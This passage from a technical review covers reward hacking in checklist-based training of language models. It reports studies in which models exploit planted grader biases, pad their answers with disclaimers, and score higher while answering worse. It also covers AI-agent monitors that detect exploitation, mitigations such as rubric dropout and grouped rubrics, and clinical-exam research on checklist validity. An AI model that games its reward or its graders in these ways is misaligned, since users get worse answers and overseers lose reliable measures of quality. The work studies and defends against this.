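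$$R = R_{\text{checklist}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Because the researchers record the two parts separately, they can see when the model starts to earn the bonus at the expense of the task.

The researchers planted four features, one per run: particular words, phrases of blessing or reassurance, self-praise, and a rigid three-part format. Each run trained Qwen3-4B on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They count exploitation as starting once the total reward has diverged from the checklist score and the feature is common among the highest-scoring responses.

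The model exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were reassuring phrases on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench, perhaps because they are too rare in those tasks for the model to come across them. The table gives the final score on HealthBench for the medical runs and on IFBench for the instruction-following runs. Before training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. Training without a planted bias raised these scores to 47.4 and 33.3.

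| Task | Planted preference | Exploitation began | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Reassuring phrases | step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | step 91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | step 301 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | step 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | step 478 | 23.7 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage on both tasks, so a run that shows no problem for 400 steps can still go badly wrong. General benchmarks did not reliably show the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of responses, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5 and the one trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard grader shares some of the planted preferences.

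The timing of exploitation depended on how strongly the feature correlated with good work. During the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, self-praise was less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, with odds ratios of 0.53 and 0.57. For particular words and reassuring phrases, the ratios were between 0.91 and 1.09. A feature that tends to appear in good responses gets reinforced along with them, so the model learns to exploit it sooner. The pattern is based on six runs, but it also held at different bonus sizes.

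Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread quickly, but the three-part format was an exception. When asked directly to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A more capable model might therefore exploit a complicated bias faster.

Wang and colleagues also used the six runs to test detectors. Their detector is an AI agent that reads the training log, compares early responses with late ones, and narrows down when a suspicious habit began. It has access to the prompts, responses, checklists and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. With Qwen3.5-Plus, its estimates of when the habit began were off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps with the same model and by 45 to 70 with three Claude models. Simpler monitors, which judged the model's reasoning and answers at fixed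 intervals, missed three of the six cases.

The agents analyzed the complete log after training had ended, so the method can't yet be used to stop a run in progress. The comparison also includes only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm. A planted bonus worth half of a perfect checklist score is probably easier for a model to find, and for a detector to spot, than the interacting small biases in a real grader.

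### Hiding items at random

A model can learn to exploit a checklist because the same items earn points at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the items less predictable by hiding a random 30% or 50% of each checklist at every step, always leaving at least three. All 16 responses to a prompt are graded on the same remaining items so that their scores are comparable. Tests use the full checklist.

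The reason to expect a benefit comes from the GRPO comparison. Before the division by $\sigma$, a response's advantage is a sum over items. Let $d_j$ be the weighted amount by which the response beats its group's average on item $j$. If each item is hidden with probability $f$, the sum over the remaining items has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_j d_j \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_j d_j^2$$

Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points on a single item and another leads by 1 point on each of four items. With $f = 0.5$, both have an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The reward for leading on a single item is therefore much less steady. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not a proven mechanism. The method also protects less against a trick that earns credit on many items at once.

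One study trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, a grader that costs at least 20 times as much, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to medical questions from HealthBench's hard subset and science questions from ResearchQA. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Late in training, its responses were mostly templates with repeated headings and placeholder lists. On the science questions, every late response ran to the length limit.

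The next table shows Claude's average score for steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied in the other. However, Yang and colleagues ran all but one of the settings only once. When they repeated the 4B medical run with 50% of the items hidden, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than without dropout. Chance differences between runs could therefore account for any of the medical gains. The gains of 5 to 7 points on science are more convincing.

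Even there, dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. The 8B science model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when dropout hid half of the checklist items. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more, since the run without dropout had reached 67.5% at that point. But finding the peak requires a better grader or a signal such as the self-internalization gap, and a developer can combine either with dropout.

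Dropout requires changing only one line in the reward calculation and adds no grading calls, because the grader already judges the whole checklist in one call. Hiding as many as 60% of the items lowered the 8B medical score by half a point compared with hiding none, probably because the remaining items no longer covered everything that mattered. Putting more weight on the items whose verdicts vary most, which is nearly the opposite approach, lowered the score by 1.2 points and increased false credit.

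Overlapping items weaken the method. If two items ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time, and the rest of the time the model can still earn reward from the trick. A variant called Block Dropout groups items with similar wording before training and hides each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the three model sizes and two subjects. However, the largest gain comes from the repeated 4B medical run, and in the earlier pair of runs with the same settings, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

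Dropout leaves the checklist items unchanged, including compound and vague ones that make false credit more likely. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such items before training, in addition to using dropout.

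## How responses can meet the checklist and still get worse

Even a grader that never gave false credit would judge a response only on what the checklist covers. For the parent asking about a toddler's fever, a doctor can quickly list what a good reply should contain, such as the warning signs and how to take a temperature. The possible faults are much harder to list, because the doctor can't predict which ones a model will produce. The reply might recommend an ice bath, blame a high fever on teething, invent a clinic's phone number, or put the urgent advice after two pages about thermometers. An item such as "contains no errors" would cover most of these faults, but the grader would have to check every claim with no hint of what to look for.

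### How much weight goes to faults

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this imbalance by having a model classify 12,956 items from the checklists for 500 prompts, and did the same for HealthBench. The table shows each kind of item's share of the total weight.

| What the item checks | Training checklists | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 31.6% |
| A list, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 12.6% |
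| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 8.6% |
| All presence items | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| Correctness of what the response says | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Something the response must avoid | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| All absence items | 8.6% | 22.5% |

Some of these classifications are debatable. For example, "Uses clear, jargon-free language" counts as a presence item, though it mostly rewards avoiding jargon. Even if every style item moved to the other group, presence items would still carry 79% of the weight in the training checklists. HealthBench is more balanced, partly because it has penalty items.

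With weights like these, a model gains most by adding content. In the medical run with the strong grader, the weighted share of presence items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because advice to see a doctor suits almost any medical question.

### Opposite preferences with and without the checklist

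To find out whether the responses had improved overall, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three frontier models compare responses from before and after this run, once with the checklist and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, but preferred the model from before the run on 78.4% when it didn't.

The graders without a checklist also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

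| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | -0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | -0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | -1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | -2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | -1.02 |

Training with a more accurate grader reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and by 0.31 with the strong one.

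The decline was smaller when the same medical model answered HealthBench prompts. Its overall rating fell by 0.24, and graders without a checklist preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where they had a clear preference. Response length is a likelier reason for the smaller decline than HealthBench's better balance of items, which Mahmoud and colleagues link to the smaller effects. Responses grew to 1.7 times their original length on HealthBench and 2.8 times on the other prompts. The balance of items can't explain the ratings, because the model never trained on HealthBench's items and these graders never saw them.

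### What the correlations can show

The comparison shows that responses changed during training, but this evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the shortage of absence items caused the decline. Testing that would require another training run with more weight on faults, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work.

The comparison used responses to the same prompt from eight stages of training, so that differences in difficulty between prompts would not distort the results. Responses that met more presence items also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting absence items had almost no correlation with length or the number of claims.

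Presence items also had almost no correlation (-0.01) with the error rate, the share of claims that were wrong. The extra errors therefore seem to come from making more claims, rather than from each claim being less reliable. But the grading prompt bases the factual correctness rating on the number of errors: 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. If one claim in ten is wrong, a response with 10 claims has one error and gets a 5, while a response with 30 claims has three errors and gets a 3. The extra errors can still harm a patient, but the lower rating doesn't mean the model knows less medicine.

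### Whether graders simply dislike length

The grading prompt also favours short answers. Its instructions are to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long response with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. These instructions are sensible, but they mean that even the graders without a checklist were following a scoring guide that penalises padding.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on ordinary weighted checklist scores in four subjects, three times in each. Two graders then compared the model's answers from before and after training, without a checklist or any indication of which was which. The table shows how often each grader preferred the answer from before training in each subject, excluding ties and cases where the choice changed with the order of the answers.

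| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, DeepSeek preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. But when it judged the same answers on separate qualities, it rated at most 1% of those it had preferred as free of repetition and unhelpful material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. It detected the padding but gave completeness more weight. GPT-5.6-luna usually chose the untrained model's answer. Graders therefore don't all penalise length, and their preferences without a checklist depend on how they weigh completeness against focus.

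The medical result is better supported, because both of these graders and all three members of Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the untrained model. But all five are AI models that were instructed to consider unnecessary length. Physicians comparing the same pairs would provide better evidence.

### Adjusting the score for length

HealthBench evaluators can correct for length directly. If $s$ is the checklist score from 0 to 1 and $L$ is the response's length in characters, the adjusted score is

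$$S_{\text{adj}} = s - c(L - 2000)$$

The constant $c$ is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard. On a 100-point scale, every 1,000 characters above 2,000 lowers the score by 2.94 points on Professional and 7.84 on Hard. A response shorter than 2,000 characters gains points at the same rate.

The adjustment changes how KMed-31B, a medical model that the South Korean company NAVER trained partly on checklist scores, appears to compare with other models. The table shows results on HealthBench Hard for models answering without a separate reasoning stage. The average lengths are calculated from the difference between the two scores.

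| Model | Unadjusted score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 4,120 | 25.25 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 38.59 | 1,670 | 41.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 2,810 | 31.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B, KMed's starting point | 22.95 | 2,570 | 18.50 |

KMed-31B's answers run about 2,120 characters over the threshold, so at 7.84 points per 1,000 characters they lose 16.6 points. The model drops from first place to third, behind GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5. Any penalty above about 1.3 points per 1,000 characters would erase its lead over GPT-5.6-sol, so that reversal doesn't depend on the penalty being as large as 7.84. KMed-31B still beats the model it started from, but by 6.8 points instead of 18.9.

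*MeditronFO* (2026), which describes a training process for open medical models, shows how much the choice of constant can matter. Training raised a 70-billion-parameter model's HealthBench Hard score by 10.0 points, or by 6.0 after adjusting for length with the smaller constant. Its answers grew by 1,355 characters, so the larger constant would subtract 10.6 points and leave the score slightly lower than before training. Adjusted scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the constant.

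### What a flat penalty gets wrong

A flat length penalty deducts as much for a necessary drug table as for a repeated disclaimer. It also applies the same 2,000-character threshold to a question about taking ibuprofen with food and to one about a patient on nine medicines.

*MDIA* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating AI models for medical questions, reports that answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47 on HealthBench Professional, often because they left out important details. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. These averages come from answers to different questions, so they don't prove that lengthening a short answer would improve it. If these scores are unadjusted, the length penalty lowers the last two to about 0.67 and 0.64, reversing their order. The developers responded by telling the system to aim for 2,000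 to 3,000 characters and never exceed 4,000, a limit that applies even to questions that need a longer answer. In one version, the average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789.

The penalty also changes which details raise the score. Meeting an item worth 4% of the score raises the total on HealthBench Hard only if it takes fewer than about 510 characters, and on Professional only if it takes fewer than about 1,360. Useful content that no item mentions now lowers the score instead of leaving it unchanged, so an incomplete checklist rewards responses that leave that content out.

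The length adjustment favors very short responses too much. An empty response that met no items and incurred no penalties would receive 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, not far below Gemma-4-31B's adjusted score. Counting characters also treats languages unequally, since a Chinese answer usually has far fewer characters than its English translation. An evaluator could reduce these problems by setting a separate length threshold for each question, based on a good physician-written answer in the same language, and giving no bonus to responses below it.

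### Grouping items that belong together

The other approach is to change the reward so that padding earns less. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, a method that sorts a checklist into two to five groups before training. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every item in the group, as in the conjunctive rule described earlier. A model also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, such as a condition that the response must not delay urgent care. The points for different groups are still summed.

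Let $W$ be the weight of a group and $p_j$ the chance that the model meets item $j$. If the chances are independent, always meeting item $i$ instead of never meeting it raises the expected reward by

$$W\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

Suppose a group of three items earns 10 points only when a response meets all three, and the model meets each of the first two independently 30% of the time. Learning to meet the third item then adds an average of 10 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9 points. If the model meets each of the others 90% of the time, the third item adds 8.1 points. An easy item therefore earns little when the model usually misses the others in its group.

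Before training the model, the researchers tested these incentives by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant detail without explaining it raised the ordinary summed reward by 7.3 points out of 100 and ProRubric's by 2.2. Adding a needless high-risk test raised the summed reward by 0.3 points and lowered ProRubric's by 5.8. But deleting the key recommendation lowered the summed reward by only 0.9 points and ProRubric's by only 2.2, and even harmless paraphrasing changed both by about 1 point.

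After training, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade medical answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench items specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on general items that HealthBench's physicians agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward for Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
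| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Summed items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Summed items, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall rating, with the checklist in view | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Summed items plus one on appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus the same item | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Training on summed items lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of those points and slightly improved coverage. For the prompt "My baby has a fever", the model trained on summed items wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' general items, while the ProRubric model wrote 5,300 and met both.

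Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved appropriateness. The researchers conclude that length is not the cause, but the test doesn't rule it out, because the shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000.

The benefit may not come from requiring items to hold together either, because a single overall rating did just as well. NAVER's developers saw a similar benefit from overall ratings when training a specialist model for health conversations, one of several they later used to teach the reasoning version of KMed-31B. The specialist scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard when trained with summed items and 50.5 with overall ratings. But the summed reward led to answers about twice as long, and after adjustment for length, the model scored 3.8 with summed items and 31.9 with overall ratings. An overall rating may stop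 rising once extra details no longer improve the general impression, whereas a sum rises with every additional item met.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to summing rather than to missing items, because combining the same items differently reduced the decline. But adding one item about answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the user recovered 8.2 points under the ordinary sum, nearly as much as grouping did (8.9). That supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that the checklist was incomplete. The added item covers almost the same qualities as the physicians' general items, which probably helped it on this measure. Combining it with ProRubric recovered 17.1 points, so both explanations are probably partly right.

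Even the best reward in the table left appropriateness 11 points below the untrained model. Training the model instead to imitate responses, each the best of six by checklist score, raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But this model lost 5.7 points on a medical licensing test and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond.

### Separating excellent responses from very good ones

Another weakness of an incomplete checklist is that very good and excellent responses can receive the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes among the best responses do the most harm in training. Their argument starts from the usual setup, which rewards high scores but limits how far the model can drift from its original behaviour. The ideal result is

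$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of response $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward, and a smaller $\beta$ allows more drift. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the relative probability of a response scoring 1.0 by $e^5$, or about 148 times as much as that of a response scoring 0.5.

Suppose the true quality of responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward ranks the best fifth in reverse order. As $\beta$ shrinks, the model converges on responses with a true quality of 0.8, the worst of that fifth. Reversing the worst fifth instead has almost no effect, because training makes those responses rare.

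To rank the best responses more accurately, Zhang and colleagues collect responses from strong models and score them with the current checklist. GPT-4.1 then compares the two highest-scoring responses and adds or refines checklist items to distinguish them. After several rounds, the new checklist provides the reward for training Qwen3-8B-Base.

In medicine, the model trained with the original checklists won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger version of Qwen3-8B. The win rate rose to 22.4% after refining the checklists with one pair of responses from a weaker model, 26.5% with one pair from a stronger model, and 34.4% with four varied pairs from strong models. The HealthBench score rose from 30.0 with the original checklists to 35.1 with the final ones. GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklist items and chose the winners, so the win rates may partly reflect its biases. HealthBench uses items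 written by physicians, but longer answers tend to score higher on it.

### Repairing items with deliberately bad answers

A checklist can also miss faults that no good response would contain. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method that looks for these faults before training. A model tries to write a response that meets every checklist item but contains a serious fault. For a question about the capital of France, the response might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. If the response gets full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the checklist. The revision must lower the bad response's score, and a review must confirm that it keeps the other valid items. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row bring no change.

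The researchers tested the checklists on nine sets of paired responses. Checklists written in one step gave the better response a higher score 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail* and 77.1% for RubricArmor. On JudgeBench, the average number of items grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so the gain came mainly from better items. Accuracy was lower, at 71.7%, when the model only described possible faults instead of writing the bad responses out in full.

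Yang and colleagues also used the checklists to train three small models. The table shows the win rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0, before and after adjusting for length.

| Source of the checklists | Plain win rate | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist training | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Written in one step | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% |

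Adjusting for length cuts RubricArmor's gain from 11.9 points to 4.7, and the gain from *Chasing the Tail* from 12.3 to 3.0. Checklist items that separate excellent responses from very good ones may often reward thoroughness, which a model can imitate by writing more. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, however, adjusting for length does not reduce either method's gain.

RubricArmor needs many model calls for each checklist, though only once, before training. In the main tests, the same model generated the attacks, judged the faults and made the repairs, so a fault it didn't recognise could go unnoticed at every step. Each repair also covers only the kind of fault that an attack has exposed. For example, an item requiring the response to place Paris in Europe would still give full credit to a response that put the city on the Rhine.

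## Whether checklist scores measure the quality they are meant to measure

If a checklist is revised to catch the fault in one bad answer, a lower score for that answer shows that the checklist now penalizes that fault. No single comparison can establish validity, which is whether the score tracks the quality an evaluator cares about, such as how well a reply helps a worried parent. According to *What counts as validity evidence?* (2013), a review of simulation-based tests in medicine, the current standard calls for evidence from five sources: content, response process (how graders arrive at their marks), internal structure (including reliability), relations with other variables, and consequences.

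Four tests can largely show whether a checklist measures the quality it is meant to measure. Its items should cover every part of that quality. The fever checklist failed this test because it had no item on dosing. Scores should agree with other measures of the same quality, such as a paediatrician's opinion of the same replies, and be largely independent of measures of other things, such as word count. They should also respond to real changes in quality, so deleting the warning signs from a good reply should lower its score.

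Agreement between graders does not show that checklist scores measure the intended quality. Two graders might both wrongly accept "watch for any worrying symptoms" as a list of warning signs, even though it names none.

Reliability does matter, because it limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. If two measures have reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, the correlation we can expect to observe between them is at most

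$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}$$

With reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, the ceiling is 0.72. Better agreement raises the ceiling, but the actual correlation can still be zero.

### Checklists in clinical examinations

Medical educators have argued for decades about whether checklist scores measure what they are meant to measure. In an objective structured clinical examination, students rotate through timed stations and perform a task at each, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient. Examiners mark them with a checklist, overall ratings (called global ratings), or both.

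Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*, tested 53 surgery residents at eight stations. One surgeon at each station filled in a task-specific checklist and then a global scale, while another used only the global scale. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in how much training the residents had, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. Filling in a checklist first did not improve the surgeons' global ratings. Global ratings also predicted independent evaluations of the finished operation better than checklist scores did.

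*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) made the stronger claim in its title, based on work in psychiatry education. The usual explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness. A novice works through every step, while an expert goes straight to the few questions that matter and loses points for skipping the rest.

Later research has been more favorable to checklists. A systematic review of 45 studies that used both checklists and ratings concluded that the evidence for checklists was not as weak as critics had thought. In an examination of internal medicine residents, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 of 27 stations, and ratings rose without a rise in checklist scores at only one station.

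### A correlation of 0.19

The most striking figure against checklists comes from Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*. They studied 144 Dutch residents who each treated one simulated emergency patient at the end of a two-week course. A single examiner marked each resident in three ways:

- a true checklist of 7 to 11 critical decisions, such as supplying oxygen, each marked yes or no for being correct and for being timely;
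- a competency scale of nine items, each rated from 1 to 7;
- one global rating from 1 to 10.

The global rating correlated 0.19 with the checklist and 0.85 with the competency scale. Scores on a separate knowledge test correlated weakly with the two rating scales (0.24 and 0.27) and not significantly with the checklist (0.14).

Both main correlations need some correction. Residents met 92%, 93% and 96% of the checklist on three of the four cases, but 40% on the other, which involved a trauma patient in shock from blood loss.

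Global ratings did not differ significantly between cases. The published averages and spreads imply that differences between the cases residents drew accounted for about 63% of the variation in checklist scores, and that the correlation with the global rating within cases was closer to 0.37. The 0.85 figure is probably too high, because the same examiner gave both ratings minutes apart, and a general impression could have shaped both (the halo effect).

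The checklist was also less reliable than the global rating. When eight examiners marked videos of 22 residents, their agreement coefficient was 0.30 for whether decisions were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely, against 0.50 for the global rating. In discussions afterwards, the examiners disagreed about which items were relevant. Dankbaar and colleagues conclude that global scales should replace checklists in general, but four cases of such unequal difficulty are limited evidence for so broad a conclusion.

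### When the checklist was more reliable

In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013), 15 interns, 15 residents and 15 consultants each scanned the same healthy man's heart with ultrasound. An expert marked the images without knowing who had made them. Checklist scores correlated with level of expertise about as strongly as global ratings did (0.74 versus 0.76). Median checklist scores were 110 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants, out of 440.

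The expert rated each feature of each image from 1 to 5, rather than yes or no, and gave 0 if the physician hadn't recorded the image. The scores could therefore reflect how good an image was as well as whether it was recorded.

Agreement between two experts was 0.95 on the checklist total, 0.66 on the checklist's mean score and 0.61 on the global rating. The two checklist figures would be the same if every total had been divided by the same number of images, so the mean was presumably taken over recorded images only. If so, much of the 0.95 reflects agreement about which images were missing. The comparison used only ten scans.

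The table lists these reliability figures beside those from *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015). The studies calculated reliability in different ways, so only figures in the same row can safely be compared.

| Study | Checklist format | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regehr and colleagues | Task-specific | 0.79 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
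| Dankbaar and colleagues | Yes/no | 0.30 and 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Rated 0 to 5 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Read and colleagues, experienced raters | Yes/no | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Read and colleagues, novice raters | Yes/no | 0.42 | 0.70 |

In the veterinary study, 12 raters watched videos of 12 students at four stations, including suturing and putting a halter on a cow. With experienced raters, differences between students accounted for 12% of the variance in checklist scores and 25% of the variance in global ratings. Differences between stations accounted for 42% and 10%, respectively. Read and colleagues note that a student who sutures quickly and cleanly can get a yes on the same items as one who fumbles repeatedly before completing each step. Their raters always filled in the checklist first, which may have helped the global ratings.

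How closely checklist scores and global ratings agree also depends on the task. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) compared the two for 93 medical students at 20 stations. The variation they shared ranged from 35% at a physical-examination station to 87% at a station on managing a patient. Students averaged 98% at the physical-examination station, so there were few differences between them for either format to detect.

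### What carries over to model grading

The complaint about thoroughness applies here too. A presence item records whether a reply names the warning signs, but not how clearly or how early. Mahmoud and colleagues found that models trained on such items gave more complete but less focused replies. In Dhole and Agichtein's sample, physicians' own writing scored low by this standard.

The prompt affects checklist scores, as the case does. If some prompts have much harder checklists than others, differences between prompts can outweigh differences in quality, and a correlation pooled over all prompts may be a poor measure of either.

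The advice to trust overall ratings is harder to apply to AI grading because it depends on expert examiners who can recognise a skilled short cut. A language model's overall rating can't be assumed to reflect the same expertise. Some of the checklist's disadvantages are also smaller for text, because a grader can reread a reply for each item, while an examiner watching an emergency can miss an action.

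Clinical examiners can compare checklist scores across groups whose order of skill is known in advance, a kind of evidence that model evaluators mostly lack. An evaluator could get it by collecting replies to the same medical questions from students, junior doctors and specialists, hiding who wrote them, and testing whether checklist scores rise with expertise. Keeping the replies similar in length would make the test stricter.

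### Whether verdicts change when they should

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how graders respond to real changes. Instead of using a checklist, the graders gave a graded score on one criterion, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence.

The researchers made small edits of two kinds. Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, register or order of clauses without changing the correct verdict. Relevant edits made the claim go beyond the evidence. For example, if a trial supports "The drug may reduce fever in children with flu", changing "children with flu" to "all children" widens the claim's scope, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" makes it more certain. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited judged whether each edit made a claim go too far.

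Let $J(x)$ be the grader's verdict on a text and $J(Tx)$ its verdict after edit $T$. Invariance and sensitivity are

$$S = \Pr[J(x)=J(Tx)] \text{ for irrelevant edits}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x)\neq J(Tx)] \text{ for relevant edits}$$

A grader that changes 1 of 20 verdicts after irrelevant edits and 6 of 20 after relevant ones has an invariance of $S = 0.95$ and a sensitivity of $R = 0.30$. Both numbers are necessary because a grader can score perfectly on one and zero on the other, either by never changing its verdict ($S = 1$, $R = 0$) or by changing it after every edit ($S = 0$, $R = 1$).

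| Grader | Invariance | Sensitivity | Wider scope | Stronger commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
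| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the graders kept their verdicts after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9% of relevant ones. All seven graders changed their verdicts more often when an edit widened a claim's scope than when it made the claim more confident. Strengthening a quantifier changed 44.5% of verdicts, while removing a hedge such as "may" changed 21%.

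The 94.5% is partly a result of the study's design. Chen and colleagues converted each grader's scores into verdicts using a cut-off that kept invariance at 0.90 or more. A looser cut-off would have raised sensitivity but lowered invariance. The relevant edits were also deliberately tiny, so a grader's score could shift in response to one without shifting enough to change the verdict. All seven graders are small or inexpensive models. The invariance figure, however, excludes edits that add padding, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether those left the claim unchanged.

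The method would suit checklists well. For each item, an evaluator could take a reply that meets the requirement, make one edit that breaks it and another that doesn't, and count how often each kind of edit changes the verdict. Bagaria and colleagues' reversed responses were a rough version of the edit that breaks the requirement.

### What agreement with people can prove

People usually trust a grader because it agrees with human labels. Chen and colleagues therefore tested how often a program could match those labels without understanding the text. The program saw only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, and had to pick the response that humans preferred in each pair. Random guessing would be right half the time.

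The program was right on 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. RewardBench was designed to keep preferred responses from being longer than rejected ones, but as a result, choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench had the best result, meaning the lowest accuracy, probably because it presents each pair in three deliberately different styles.

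Matching 67% of MT-Bench votes therefore doesn't show that a grader can measure quality. But people may prefer longer answers because those answers contain more of what was asked for, so the votes aren't necessarily shallow.

### Verdicts that the criteria don't explain

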